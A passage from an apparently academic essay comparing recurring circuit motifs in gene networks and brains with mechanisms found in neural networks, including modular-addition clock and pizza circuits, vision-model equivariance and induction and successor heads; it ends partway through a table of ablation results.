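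The flat view has some empirical support. Luo (2021), in *Architectures of Neuronal Circuits*, reviews circuit motifs common to diverse brain regions and animal species. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *The atoms of neural computation*, found no consensus on the much stronger idea that the whole cerebral cortex repeats one canonical circuit, nearly four decades after that idea's classic formulation. Levy's view doesn't require a single canonical circuit, since several recurrent patterns would be enough.

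### How researchers identify a network motif

Biologists often draw gene regulation as a network of nodes and arrows. An arrow from X to Y means that gene X makes a protein, called a transcription factor, that turns gene Y on or off. A network motif is a small pattern of arrows that occurs far more often in the real network than in randomised versions of it.

The standard example is the feedforward loop, in which X regulates Y, and X and Y both regulate Z. Kashtan, Itzkovitz and colleagues, in *Topological Generalizations of network motifs*, list 42 of these loops in the bacterium *E. coli*, in a network of 423 nodes and 519 arrows. A rough calculation shows how few we should expect by chance. If the arrows fell at random, each possible arrow would be present with a probability of about $519/423^2$. There are about $423^3$ ways to choose X, Y and Z, and each choice needs three arrows, so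 the expected number of loops is

$$423^3 \times \left(\frac{519}{423^2}\right)^3 = \left(\frac{519}{423}\right)^3 \approx 1.8.$$

This comparison is too easy to pass, because a few regulators control a great many genes and loops will tend to form around them anyway. One regulator, CRP, is the X in 16 of the 42 loops. Researchers therefore shuffle the arrows in a way that preserves how many enter and leave each node. They count the pattern in many such networks and calculate

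$$z = \frac{N_{\text{real}} - \text{mean}(N_{\text{random}})}{\text{SD}(N_{\text{random}})},$$

the number of standard deviations by which the real count exceeds the average random one. The feedforward loop is a motif by this standard in *E. coli*, in yeast, in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, and in some electronic circuits.

The result still depends on what the randomised networks preserve. Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs*, discuss the criticism that earlier comparisons had not adequately allowed for the physical distance between nodes, which affects whether they can interact. When other researchers included distance, they found that a different pattern, the bi-fan, was the most prevalent motif in the gene networks of both *E. coli* and yeast.

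A high count doesn't reveal what a motif does, so researchers also model its behaviour. Suppose that all three arrows in a feedforward loop activate their targets, and that Z needs both X and Y. When a signal switches X on, the cell starts to make protein Y and also loses some of it at a rate $\alpha$. In suitable units,

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = 1 - \alpha Y,$$

so Y rises towards a maximum of $Y_{\max} = 1/\alpha$. The cell begins to make Z when Y passes a threshold $T$, which happens after a delay of

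$$\tau = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(1 - \frac{T}{Y_{\max}}\right).$$

If the threshold is half the maximum, the delay is about $0.69/\alpha$. A signal shorter than this has no effect on Z, but production of Z stops as soon as X switches off. Kashtan and colleagues call this a persistence detector because it responds only to lasting signals. In one group of loops in *E. coli*, X is CRP, which responds to a shortage of glucose, Y responds to a sugar derived from maltose, and the Z genes let the cell take up and use maltose.

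### Testing for common origin

A motif might be common because evolution arrived at the same arrangement many times, or because cells duplicated a few ancestral circuits, including both the genes and the connections between them. Conant and Wagner (2003), in *Convergent evolution of gene circuits*, devised a test to distinguish these possibilities.

They compared all the circuits of one type in an organism, such as all its feedforward loops. They counted two circuits as related if the genes in every corresponding position had similar enough sequences to be duplicates: X with X, Y with Y and Z with Z. This sorts $n$ circuits into $C$ families, each with its own origin. Their index of common ancestry is

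$$A = 1 - \frac{C}{n},$$

which is zero if every circuit arose independently and close to one if a large set of circuits all descend from one ancestor. They also recorded the size of the largest family. Because yeast has many duplicate genes, some circuits will look related by chance, so they used permutation tests to estimate how often this would happen.

| Circuit type | Circuits | Families | $A$ | Largest family |
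|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* feedforward loops | 11 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| *E. coli* bi-fans | 27 | 27 | 0 | 1 |
| Yeast feedforward loops | 48 | 44 | 0.082 | 5 |
| Yeast bi-fans | 542 | 435 | 0.197 | 49 |

In *E. coli*, no two circuits of the same type were related, though the set of feedforward loops was much smaller than the one Kashtan and colleagues later used. In yeast, 43 of the 48 feedforward loops had independent origins and the other five formed one family. A family that large was marginally significant (P = 0.05), but the result was not robust when Conant and Wagner changed the threshold for counting a regulatory interaction as real. Common ancestry was more frequent among the yeast bi-fans, but no more than expected by chance (P = 0.18).

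The criterion is strict, because it counts two loops as independent even when the genes in only one of their three positions are unrelated. A second test partly addresses this by checking whether a gene is more likely to belong to a feedforward loop if its duplicate does, as it should be if circuits inherited some of their genes. In yeast, the probability rose only from 38% to 42%, which was not statistically significant.

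Similarities between species suggest the same conclusion. The evolutionary biologist Matthew Hahn told Genome Biology (2004) that feedforward loops occur in both *E. coli* and yeast, but with different genes. Kashtan and colleagues found that loops in the two organisms often respond to similar conditions, such as a lack of nitrogen, although the loops' genes are unrelated.

Independent origin supports a template because the arrangement is then the main thing the circuits have in common. If one circuit is a copy of another, their corresponding parts are related by descent, and their similar wiring may have been inherited along with the parts. The copies can still share a template, but they add little evidence that the arrangement is useful. Similarly, if a developer fine-tunes one language model into two versions, both start with the same attention heads, so finding an induction mechanism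 in each is weak evidence that models tend to develop one. Finding the mechanism in two networks trained from different random initial weights is better evidence.

Conant and Wagner argue that repeated evolution makes "a strong case" for optimal design, but this doesn't follow directly. They point out that new regulatory connections arise easily, which gives natural selection plenty of variation. But this also makes it easier for a pattern to arise repeatedly without selection. In *Does Selection Mold Molecular Networks?*, Wagner (2003) raises the possibility that the structure of a molecular network reflects its history, as the streets of a medieval city do. Independent origin rules out copying, but to show that selection favoured the loop, we would also need to know how often mutation alone produces one.

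### Whether the wiring determines the function

The main objection to treating motifs as explanatory patterns is that circuits with the same wiring can do different things. Ingram and colleagues examined the bi-fan, in which two regulators each control the same two genes. They modelled five variants, based on examples in yeast, using about 30 differential equations and the same rate constants throughout. In one variant, each target gene became active only when both regulators were present (an AND gate). In another, either regulator was enough (an OR gate). A third passed its two inputs through as two outputs. Ingram and colleagues concluded that the bi-fan has no characteristic behaviour.

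The feedforward loop has a similar problem. It detects persistent signals if its arrows all activate, but other combinations of activation and repression can make it generate a pulse or speed up a response. It also forms part of different larger structures in different networks. Kashtan and colleagues looked for versions of the loop with extra copies of X, Y or Z:

- In *E. coli* and yeast, one X and one Y typically control several Z genes. If the genes have different thresholds, this arrangement can switch them on in a particular order, as in the assembly of the bacterial flagellum.
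- In *C. elegans*, several X neurons feed into one Y and one Z. In a model of such a circuit, two brief signals from different sensory neurons could trigger a response together when neither could do so alone.
- In electronic chips, the loop is usually part of a structure with two inputs and two outputs. This belongs to a standard module that computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its inputs is true.

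All three networks contain the feedforward loop, but explaining the chip as a persistence detector would be a mistake.

Defenders of motifs can respond by making the template more specific. Qian, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Colored motifs reveal computational building blocks in the C. elegans brain*, labelled each of the worm's neurons as a sensory neuron, a motor neuron or an interneuron, which connects other neurons. The chain from a sensory neuron through an interneuron to a motor neuron was the most over-represented of the labelled three-neuron patterns, even though unlabelled three-neuron chains are not unusually common in the worm. The function of this labelled chain is also easy to see. In Kitcher's terms, the labels make the pattern more stringent, but they also make it less general, because it no longer applies to organisms without motor neurons, such as yeast.

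*Form and function in gene regulatory networks* (Ahnert and Fink, 2016) defines function more broadly. It treats each node as either on or off and considers every possible rule for updating it from its inputs. The feedforward loop allows 128 combinations of rules and ends in a single steady state under all of them. A loop in which X regulates Y, Y regulates Z, and Z regulates X can cycle through states indefinitely under some rules. Across 13 three-node patterns, those with simpler dynamics tended to be more common in real networks.

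This shows that wiring constrains behaviour, but only weakly. In the feedforward loop, X receives no input, so it settles immediately. Y settles next because it depends only on X, and Z settles last. The same argument applies to any pattern without a cycle. Ahnert and Fink can therefore explain why some kinds of wiring are more common than others, but they can't determine whether a particular feedforward loop detects persistence or generates pulses.

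Making the template more specific seems the better response, and it brings motifs closer to mechanism schemas. A schema specifies activities as well as connections, so "both regulators must bind before the gene becomes active" and "either regulator is enough" belong to different schemas even if the arrows are the same. A bare motif is more like a sketch, with the activities still missing. The induction template partly avoids this objection because it specifies what each kind of head does, not only that one feeds into the other.

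### Neural reuse

The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson has proposed a different source of unity in the brain. On his theory of neural reuse, circuits that developed or evolved for one purpose acquire further uses, often without losing the original one. Broca's area, for example, is known for its role in producing speech, but brain-imaging studies have also linked it to planning and recognizing actions. Anderson argues that tasks often differ less in which regions they use than in how those regions work together.

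Neural reuse is nearly the opposite of what Conant and Wagner found in yeast, where circuits built from unrelated parts have the same arrangement. Anderson's tasks use the same parts in different arrangements. A catalogue of recurrent patterns could miss this kind of unity, because two tasks that rely on Broca's area may have no larger pattern in common. To explain both tasks by what the region does, we would need to know that it performs the same operation in each. Anderson therefore distinguishes a region's local operation from its uses in different tasks.

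The evidence for reuse depends on what counts as the same part. A region in a brain scan contains so many neurons that two tasks can activate it while relying on different cells. As with the components of a network, a region can also be active during a task without contributing to it. Studies of brain damage, which resemble ablations, provide better evidence. But an injury usually destroys many neighbouring groups of neurons at once, so it could impair two tasks that rely on different neurons.

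## Networks that learn modular addition: one algorithm, different circuits

Researchers can ensure that circuits in neural networks arise independently by training many networks on one task from different random initial weights, whereas biologists have to infer independent origin from gene sequences. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with modular addition, the task of adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$, the modulus. On a clock face $p$ is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. The network receives $a$ and $b$ and has to output $a + b \bmod p$.

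### The trigonometric algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. They showed it 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon answered all its training pairs correctly but failed on the others until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

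By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds:

1. The embedding places each number on a circle. The number $a$ becomes the point $(\cos w_k a, \sin w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$. The whole number $k$ is the frequency, and the network uses several frequencies at once.
2. The attention heads and MLP block combine the two points into $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$, using identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$. This amounts to adding the two angles.
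3. The output weights compare the result with every possible answer $c$ and add up the frequencies, so that the logit of $c$ is approximately

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight the network gives to frequency $k$.

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer, because $a+b-c$ is then a multiple of $p$. Take $p = 7$, $a = 5$ and $b = 4$, so that the right answer is 2. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart, so 5 sits at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. The angles add up to 462.9°, or 102.9° after a full turn, which is the position of 2. If the network uses frequencies 1 and 3 with equal weight, the possible answers score as follows:

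| $c$ | Frequency 1 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| 4 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.22 | −1.12 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.22 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the answers 1 and 3 score within 0.38 of the right one. Adding frequency 3 sharply lowers both scores, and the right answer's lead over the runner-up grows to 1.60. With a large modulus, wrong answers can score even closer to the right one on a single frequency. At modulus 113, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35.

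The evidence for this algorithm is unusually good. The network relied on five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and the formula with those five explained 95% of the variance in its logits. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly followed a single frequency, and replacing their activity with the matching trigonometric expression raised the network's error by only 3%. Ablating any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the error substantially. The rest of the logits was noise, since ablating it reduced the error by 70%.

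### Why the frequencies differ between networks

The formula is the template, and the frequencies fill its blanks. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks that differed only in their random seed. All four used the same algorithm, with these frequencies:

- seed 1: 2, 9, 19, 31
- seed 2: 40, 44, 53
- seed 3: 31, 45, 49, 52
- seed 4: 17, 32, 42, 51

The five networks show no sign of converging on particular frequencies. Three frequencies (31, 42 and 52) each occur in two networks, and none occurs in three. We would expect 2.8 such coincidences if each network's frequencies were chosen at random, because there are only 56 distinct frequencies ($k$ and $113-k$ give the same cosine). One could still call the repeated frequencies shared components, since two networks that both use frequency 42 have neurons with matching functions.

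Since 113 is prime, we can relabel every number by multiplying it by 14 (modulo 113), and all the sums remain correct. This turns a network that uses frequency 1 into one that uses frequency 14. The task favours neither frequency, so the choice between them depends on the initial weights and the sample of training pairs.

The formula is an informative template because the trained networks use only a few frequencies, and the same ones appear in the embedding, the neurons and the output weights. If any number of frequencies were allowed, even a lookup table that gives the right answer a score of 1 and every other answer 0 would fit, since its scores exactly equal a constant plus all 56 cosines in equal proportions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, measure unification by how much more probable an explanation makes a set of observations together than separately. The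 formula does well by this standard within one network, because we can use the frequencies in the output weights to predict those in the neurons, but we can't use them to predict the frequencies in the next network.

The algorithm also appeared in two-layer networks and with other moduli. Nanda and colleagues report that every network that was trained with weight decay and generalized used some version of it. The formula explained 84% to 92% of the variance in the logits of five two-layer networks, but only 64% in one network trained on 80% of the pairs.

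The networks also resembled one another in how they developed. Barez and colleagues consider grokking the setting where researchers have best shown how to track a mechanism before it affects behaviour. In the main network, the trigonometric circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while test accuracy stayed low. Test accuracy then rose suddenly as weight decay removed what the network had memorized. All five networks finished memorizing at around the same time, but formed the circuit at different times.

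### Clock and pizza circuits

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) soon called this unified picture into question. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, they trained networks on addition modulo 59 and found two ways of getting from the circle to the answer. One is the procedure described above, which they named the clock. The other, the pizza, averages the two points instead of adding their angles.

The average of two points on a circle is their midpoint, which lies inside the circle. In the example with $p = 7$ and frequency 1, the midpoint of 5 and 4 lies at 231.4°. Doubling this gives 462.9°, the same total the clock gets by addition. The midpoint of 1 and 1, which also sum to 2, lies directly opposite, at 51.4°. Doubling that gives 102.9°, which is the same position on the circle as 462.9°. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints along one line through the centre. The network has to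 determine which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, a midpoint belongs to.

The clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention makes possible because an attention head multiplies an attention weight by a value. The pizza needs only absolute values, which an MLP can compute easily. One approximation that does the job is $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$, which doubles the angle. The pizza's score for answer $c$ at one frequency is then

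$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right)\right| \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right).$$

The second factor is the clock's formula. The first factor depends on how far apart the inputs are, and is near zero when they are almost opposite each other on the circle. At frequency 1, it is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, which has the same answer, because the midpoint of the inputs 6 and 3 is near the centre. The pizza algorithm compensates by using other frequencies, at which the same two numbers are closer together.

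Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the circuits apart. They compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one whose attention they fixed to weight all positions equally. In the network with fixed attention, the logit of the right answer depended strongly on $a-b$. When they isolated a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in this network's logits and the clock formula only 75%. If a network averages the two embeddings, small changes to either one should affect the logits in the same way. They measured this similarity at 99% with fixed attention and 33% with ordinary attention.

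They then varied how much of the ordinary attention each network kept. Networks tended to learn pizzas below a certain threshold and clocks above it. The threshold was higher in wider networks, and some networks seemed to use a clock at some frequencies and a pizza at others. All the networks in this comparison answered every test pair correctly, so one could not tell from their answers alone which procedure they used.

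This comparison covers only networks whose embeddings formed clean circles, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones. In the other networks, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. Some of these networks may differ less from the circular ones than they appear to. The test for circularity requires each of the four main directions of variation in the embeddings to follow a wave of a single frequency, so a network that mixed two frequencies in one direction would fail it.

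Whether the clock and pizza circuits share a template depends on how strict the template is. Both circuits place numbers on circles, and both end with the same cosine. A template that specifies only these steps covers both circuits, while one that also requires the network to multiply its inputs covers only the clock. The looser template still excludes memorization, but it doesn't specify how the network combines its inputs, which is most of the computation.

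### Networks trained on other group operations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements that meets certain conditions. Another is $S_5$, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a single algorithm for all finite groups.

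Their algorithm relies on what mathematicians call a representation, which assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each element $a$ so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. The network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each answer $c$ by

$$\text{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right),$$

where $c^{-1}$ is the element that undoes $c$, and the trace (tr) is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, as it is for the right answer. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. Nanda's formula is therefore a special case, with a choice of representation in place of a choice of frequency.

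In their main test, Chughtai and colleagues found that an MLP trained on $S_5$ used two of the six non-trivial representations, "sign" and "standard". These two explained 85% of the variance in the logits. The embeddings used essentially 17 of the 120 available dimensions, exactly as many as the two representations need. Networks with other seeds and architectures also fitted the algorithm, but differed in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. They concluded that the results favour weak universality over strong.

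Stander and colleagues disagreed in *Grokking group multiplication with cosets* (2024). According to later researchers, they examined networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and concluded that the networks used circuits based on cosets. A coset is the set of elements produced by combining every member of a smaller group with one fixed element. In $S_5$, for example, the 24 rearrangements that move the first object to third place form a coset. A network can find the answer by working out which cosets contain it, until only one candidate is left.

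Wu and colleagues (2024) pointed out the difficulty this creates in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi summarize it, researchers had produced two seemingly valid explanations of the same model that proposed inconsistent mechanisms. Some of the mathematics, however, suggests that the accounts are closer than they look. A rearrangement of five objects can be written as a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones, whose entry in row 3 and column 1 is 1 if the first object moves to third place. That entry is part of a representation, but it also records whether the rearrangement belongs to the coset just described. The standard representation is what remains of these matrices after removing a constant part, so we should expect embeddings to lie in it on either account.

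The two accounts still differ about whether the network then multiplies matrices or checks membership of cosets. As with the clock and pizza algorithms, the evidence about embeddings and logits doesn't settle what happens between them. An account that reconciled the two would have to specify an operation on the neurons that fits both descriptions.

### One abstract algorithm for different architectures

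McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, tried to bring all these accounts under one template, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders when the divisors have no common factors. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 (7 × 13) that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, so the answer lies where several cosets intersect.

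A neuron can respond to exact cosets if its frequency divides the modulus. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, its wave repeats every six numbers, so it responds identically to every number in the coset 1, 7, 13 and so on. With modulus 67, the wave never repeats exactly, but it still takes similar values at numbers about six apart. McCracken and colleagues call the set of numbers around a peak of such a wave an approximate coset. In their template, the network uses a few frequencies and, for each, has neurons that respond to different approximate cosets containing the answer. The output weights combine these responses. The networks therefore have in common which sets of numbers activate their neurons, but not how the weights produce this activity.

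The template also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose it chooses $m$ at random and weights them equally. With probability at least $\rho$, the right answer beats every other by more than a fraction $\delta$ of its own score if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1},$$

where $n$ is the modulus. For modulus 113, an even chance of a 10% lead takes four frequencies, which is close to the three to five that Nanda and colleagues found. Squaring the modulus, to 12,769, only raises the number to eight.

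To test the template, McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, including transformers with the two kinds of attention that Zhong and colleagues had compared. They then fitted simple waves to the neurons. In the first layer, a single wave in $a$ plus the same wave in $b$ fitted nearly all neurons, whatever the architecture. When they replaced the neurons with the fitted waves, accuracy stayed at 100% across most of the training settings they tried. Later layers of transformers also needed waves in $a+b$. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, as predicted.

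The one clear exception was MLPs with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learn every available frequency. The number of these frequencies is about half the modulus. Adding a layer or a trainable embedding reduces the number learned to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. These MLPs fit the idea that neurons are tuned to approximate cosets, but not the idea that a few frequencies are enough.

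The template's description of later layers is too loose to exclude anything. According to the template, neurons in these layers respond to "linear combinations" of approximate cosets, and the definition allows an approximate coset to be almost any length. Subtracting a run of three numbers from a run of four leaves a single number, so such combinations can produce any pattern. The claims about single waves in the first layer and about the number of frequencies are much more restrictive, and a network that had memorized its data would violate them.

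The template's history is also a reason for caution. McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to learn the exact theorem when the modulus has factors. Often only one of the frequencies they found divided the modulus, so they relaxed the definition of a coset to cover the others too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that no small change would improve the balance between fit and simplicity. The template has not yet been shown to meet this standard, since its inventors have just widened it. But they had good reason to widen it, because neurons with the two kinds of frequency behaved alike. Networks trained with modulus 66 also preferred frequencies that give exact cosets, which makes sense if the exact theorem is the ideal case.

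The case for extending the account to other groups is weaker. McCracken and colleagues argue that approximate cosets unite modular addition with permutations, since Stander and colleagues had found coset circuits in networks trained on permutations. McCracken and colleagues ran no permutation experiments themselves, and they present the general claim about group multiplication as a conjecture. That claim also depends on the coset account being right, which is disputed.

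### The shapes that clock and pizza networks share

Most of the same researchers then looked for something less abstract that clock and pizza networks have in common. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) took all the first-layer neurons that share a frequency and treated their joint activity for each pair $(a, b)$ as a point in space. The points for all the pairs form a shape.

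They assumed that each neuron adds a wave in $a$ to a wave in $b$, and proved that only two shapes are likely under this assumption. If the two waves peak at the same number in every neuron, the points form a disc, the same one that contains the pizza's midpoints. If the peaks are independent, the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in four dimensions. A clock would produce a ring instead, because adding the angles places each pair according to its sum.

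Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared four architectures: a transformer with fixed attention, a transformer with ordinary attention, an MLP that receives the sum of the two embeddings, and an MLP that receives them concatenated. The MLP with concatenated embeddings produced a torus. The other three produced discs, with more than 99% of the variance in two dimensions. This was true even of a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They also compared where neurons peak in hundreds of networks, using a distance that is zero for identical distributions. The two kinds of transformer were about 0.03 apart, and each was 0.17 to 0.20 from the MLP that produced a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

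This result is compatible with Nanda and colleagues' finding of $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ in the MLP. They measured the neurons' outputs, after the nonlinear function, whereas the new paper measures the neurons' inputs. Neurons can receive a disc and still help to produce a ring, because the nonlinear function can supply the missing multiplication. The result does conflict with Zhong and colleagues' claim that attention has already done this multiplication.

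Even there, the evidence is more mixed than the conclusion suggests. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated the older measures for all 205,379 combinations of $a$, $b$ and $c$. The two kinds of transformer differed by 0.78 on the similarity of the two embeddings' effects, which is a large difference, though some individual networks were still impossible to classify. Both were further from the MLP that adds its inputs than from each other on the same measure. Some neurons in transformers with ordinary attention also contained a term in $a+b$, which the paper attributes to attention acting as a weak nonlinearity. Most plausibly, these networks mostly use the pizza algorithm, with a little of the clock's multiplication.

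Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that the networks all share one universal shape, a torus, or linear projections of it, such as a disc. This is less of a coincidence than it sounds, because the torus's four coordinates are the two circular embeddings side by side, and any layer that only takes weighted sums of them must produce a projection of the torus. The shared shape therefore means that the numbers lie on circles and that the network hasn't multiplied them together before its first nonlinear step. This is a real but modest template. It excludes the clock's ring, so finding that ring in a supposed clock network, where researchers looked for it, would have refuted the template. But the template covers only the early part of the computation and explains little about how the different networks turn a disc or a torus into an answer.

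### What an exact task can tell us about others

Modular addition has advantages that other tasks lack, since it has few enough inputs to check them all and mathematicians already knew which functions suit the problem. Someone interpreting a language model has no comparable list of functions to try. Nanda and colleagues add that their analysis took a lot of manual work even though a single circuit can solve the task, and that larger models use many circuits.

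The agreement between networks also depends on how researchers trained them. With modulus 53, networks generalized only after Nanda and colleagues increased the weight decay. With modulus 113, networks trained on 20% of the pairs or less were still memorizing after 40,000 passes. Even when a compact algorithm exists, a network may not learn it, as with language models that use separate heuristics for arithmetic. Finding one template in these small networks is therefore weak evidence that we would find one for a less orderly task.

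That networks differ on modular addition also doesn't mean they will differ more on other tasks. The frequencies vary because they are interchangeable in this task. With modulus 66, where they are not, networks learned some frequencies more often than others. A task in which one solution is clearly easier to learn than the rest could produce more similar circuits than modular addition does. The difference between the clock and the pizza is a better reason to expect variation elsewhere, because it came from the architecture. Two language models with different kinds of attention may likewise share an algorithm but differ in its intermediate steps.

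## Circuit motifs that recur across vision and language models

Researchers were looking for circuits that recur in different networks before anyone had worked out how a network does modular addition. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an influential essay about image classifiers, argued that features are the basic units of a network, that weights connect them into circuits, and that people can study both rigorously. It also argued for universality, the claim that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter item about the essay, credited it with substantive evidence for the claims about features and circuits, but universality was still largely a hypothesis.

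Much of this work concerned InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. The researchers kept finding the same abstract patterns in this network and others. They called these patterns "motifs", a word borrowed from systems biology, but used it more loosely, for patterns they noticed while studying circuits, without comparing the circuits with randomised networks. They expected the study of motifs to become important. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a later series of articles, quotes this expectation as one of the field's original motivations.

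### Two motifs in vision networks

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same weights at every position in an image and can recognise a curve equally well anywhere. Its design does not do the same for rotation, but networks can learn to handle rotation. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah et al., 2020) showed that networks learn several transformed copies of one feature, such as curve detectors for different orientations, and that symmetric weights connect these copies.

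A network is equivariant to rotation if rotating the image changes the network's activity in a corresponding way. Suppose that $x_\theta$ is the activity of a neuron that detects short curves with orientation $\theta$, and that the next layer has a family of neurons for longer curves. The activity of the one with orientation $\phi$ is

$$y_\phi = f\left(\sum_\theta g(\phi-\theta)\,x_\theta\right),$$

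where $f$ is a nonlinear function and the weight $g$ depends only on the difference between the two orientations. The weight might be positive for a small difference, since short curves make up longer ones with a similar orientation, and negative for a large one. Rotating the image by $\delta$ passes each neuron's activity to the neuron $\delta$ further along, so $x_\theta$ becomes $x_{\theta-\delta}$. Substituting this into the equation turns $y_\phi$ into $y_{\phi-\delta}$. The activity of the second family therefore moves along by $\delta$ as well, and otherwise stays the same. (In a real network, the weights also have a spatial arrangement, which has to rotate from one neuron to the next.)

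This symmetry makes the circuit much easier to explain. If two families each cover eight orientations, there are 64 connections between them but only eight values of $g$. An explanation of how the network detects horizontal curves also works for vertical ones once we change the angle. The symmetry is only approximate, and some families lack a member.

The second motif is union over cases. InceptionV1 recognises a dog's head whichever way it faces, and does so in stages:

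1. One group of neurons detects heads that face left, and a mirror-image group detects heads that face right.
2. Each group inhibits the other, which sharpens the contrast between the two cases.
3. A neuron in a later layer receives positive weights from both groups, so it responds to either kind of head.

The network could have used a cruder method, such as responding to any image that contains fur, eyes and a snout. Saying that it uses the motif is therefore a claim about its intermediate steps, which a researcher can check by looking for the separate detectors.

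Both motifs are templates because they specify what each group of neurons does and how the groups connect, but not which neurons or features are involved. The equivariance template also does not specify the transformation. It covers reflection as well as rotation, so it applies to the two groups of dog-head detectors too. The union template has to require that the cases be versions of the same thing. Otherwise it could include a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, since such a neuron may also receive positive weights from two kinds of detector.

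The evidence for these motifs comes largely from the weights, which show directly how one layer can affect the next. This is better evidence than a resemblance between two patterns of activity, but weights alone don't show how much a circuit contributes to the network's outputs.

### Induction heads and successor heads

The induction head is the best-documented recurring mechanism in language models. Olsson and colleagues classified heads in 34 transformers by what they attend to and what they copy, but had strong causal evidence only for small models. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, examined three more models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which each use about a billion parameters per token. Xu counts a head as an induction head if, on artificial repetitions, it attends to the token after the earlier occurrence at least 50 times as strongly as to other positions.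 By this measure, all three models developed induction heads within the first 2% of their training. When Xu trained a smaller model six times, different heads became induction heads in different runs.

Xu's criterion covers only attention, so a head that attended to the right token but copied nothing would also meet it. Removing the induction heads lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points in Pythia and 18 in OLMo on a task where the model had to recall which city a person lives in. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, accuracy fell by at most 3 points in any of the models.

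A successor head attends to an item in an ordered series and makes the next item more likely, such as "Wednesday" after "Tuesday". Its value and output matrices together turn the current item into its successor. This definition is stricter than one based on attention alone, because it also specifies what the head does with the information. According to Xu's summary, Gould, Ong and colleagues identified successor heads in GPT-2 small, Pythia 410M and several other models.

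Xu tested the three larger models on 118 sequences of days, months, ordinals and numbers, which they continued correctly 76% to 81% of the time. For each model, Xu ablated the five heads that attended most selectively from the last item to itself. In OLMo, all five were in the first layer, and accuracy fell by 81 points. But ablating five random heads in the same layer lowered accuracy by 58 points on average, so much of the damage probably came from disrupting the model's basic processing of its input. In OLMoE, accuracy fell by only 2 points. Pythia's top candidate gave 91% of its attention to the previous token and 7% to the current one, which is not how a successor head should behave.

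The ablations neither confirm nor refute the claim that the successor heads Gould and colleagues described recur in many models, because Xu selected heads by attention and did not require them to increment anything. A selected head could attend to "Tuesday" and pass it on unchanged.

### The same tasks in three language models

Xu mainly asked whether different models rely on the same types of heads for the same tasks. Pythia's developers trained it on a text collection called the Pile, whereas Xu describes OLMo and OLMoE as trained on a different collection, DCLM. OLMoE is also a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only 8 of the 64 available MLP blocks.

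For each task, Xu ablated heads with a particular attention pattern and measured the effect on accuracy, then did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The table gives the results for 500 sentences of the Mary and John type. Changes are in percentage points, with the average for random heads in brackets where Xu reports it for all three models.

| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
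|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
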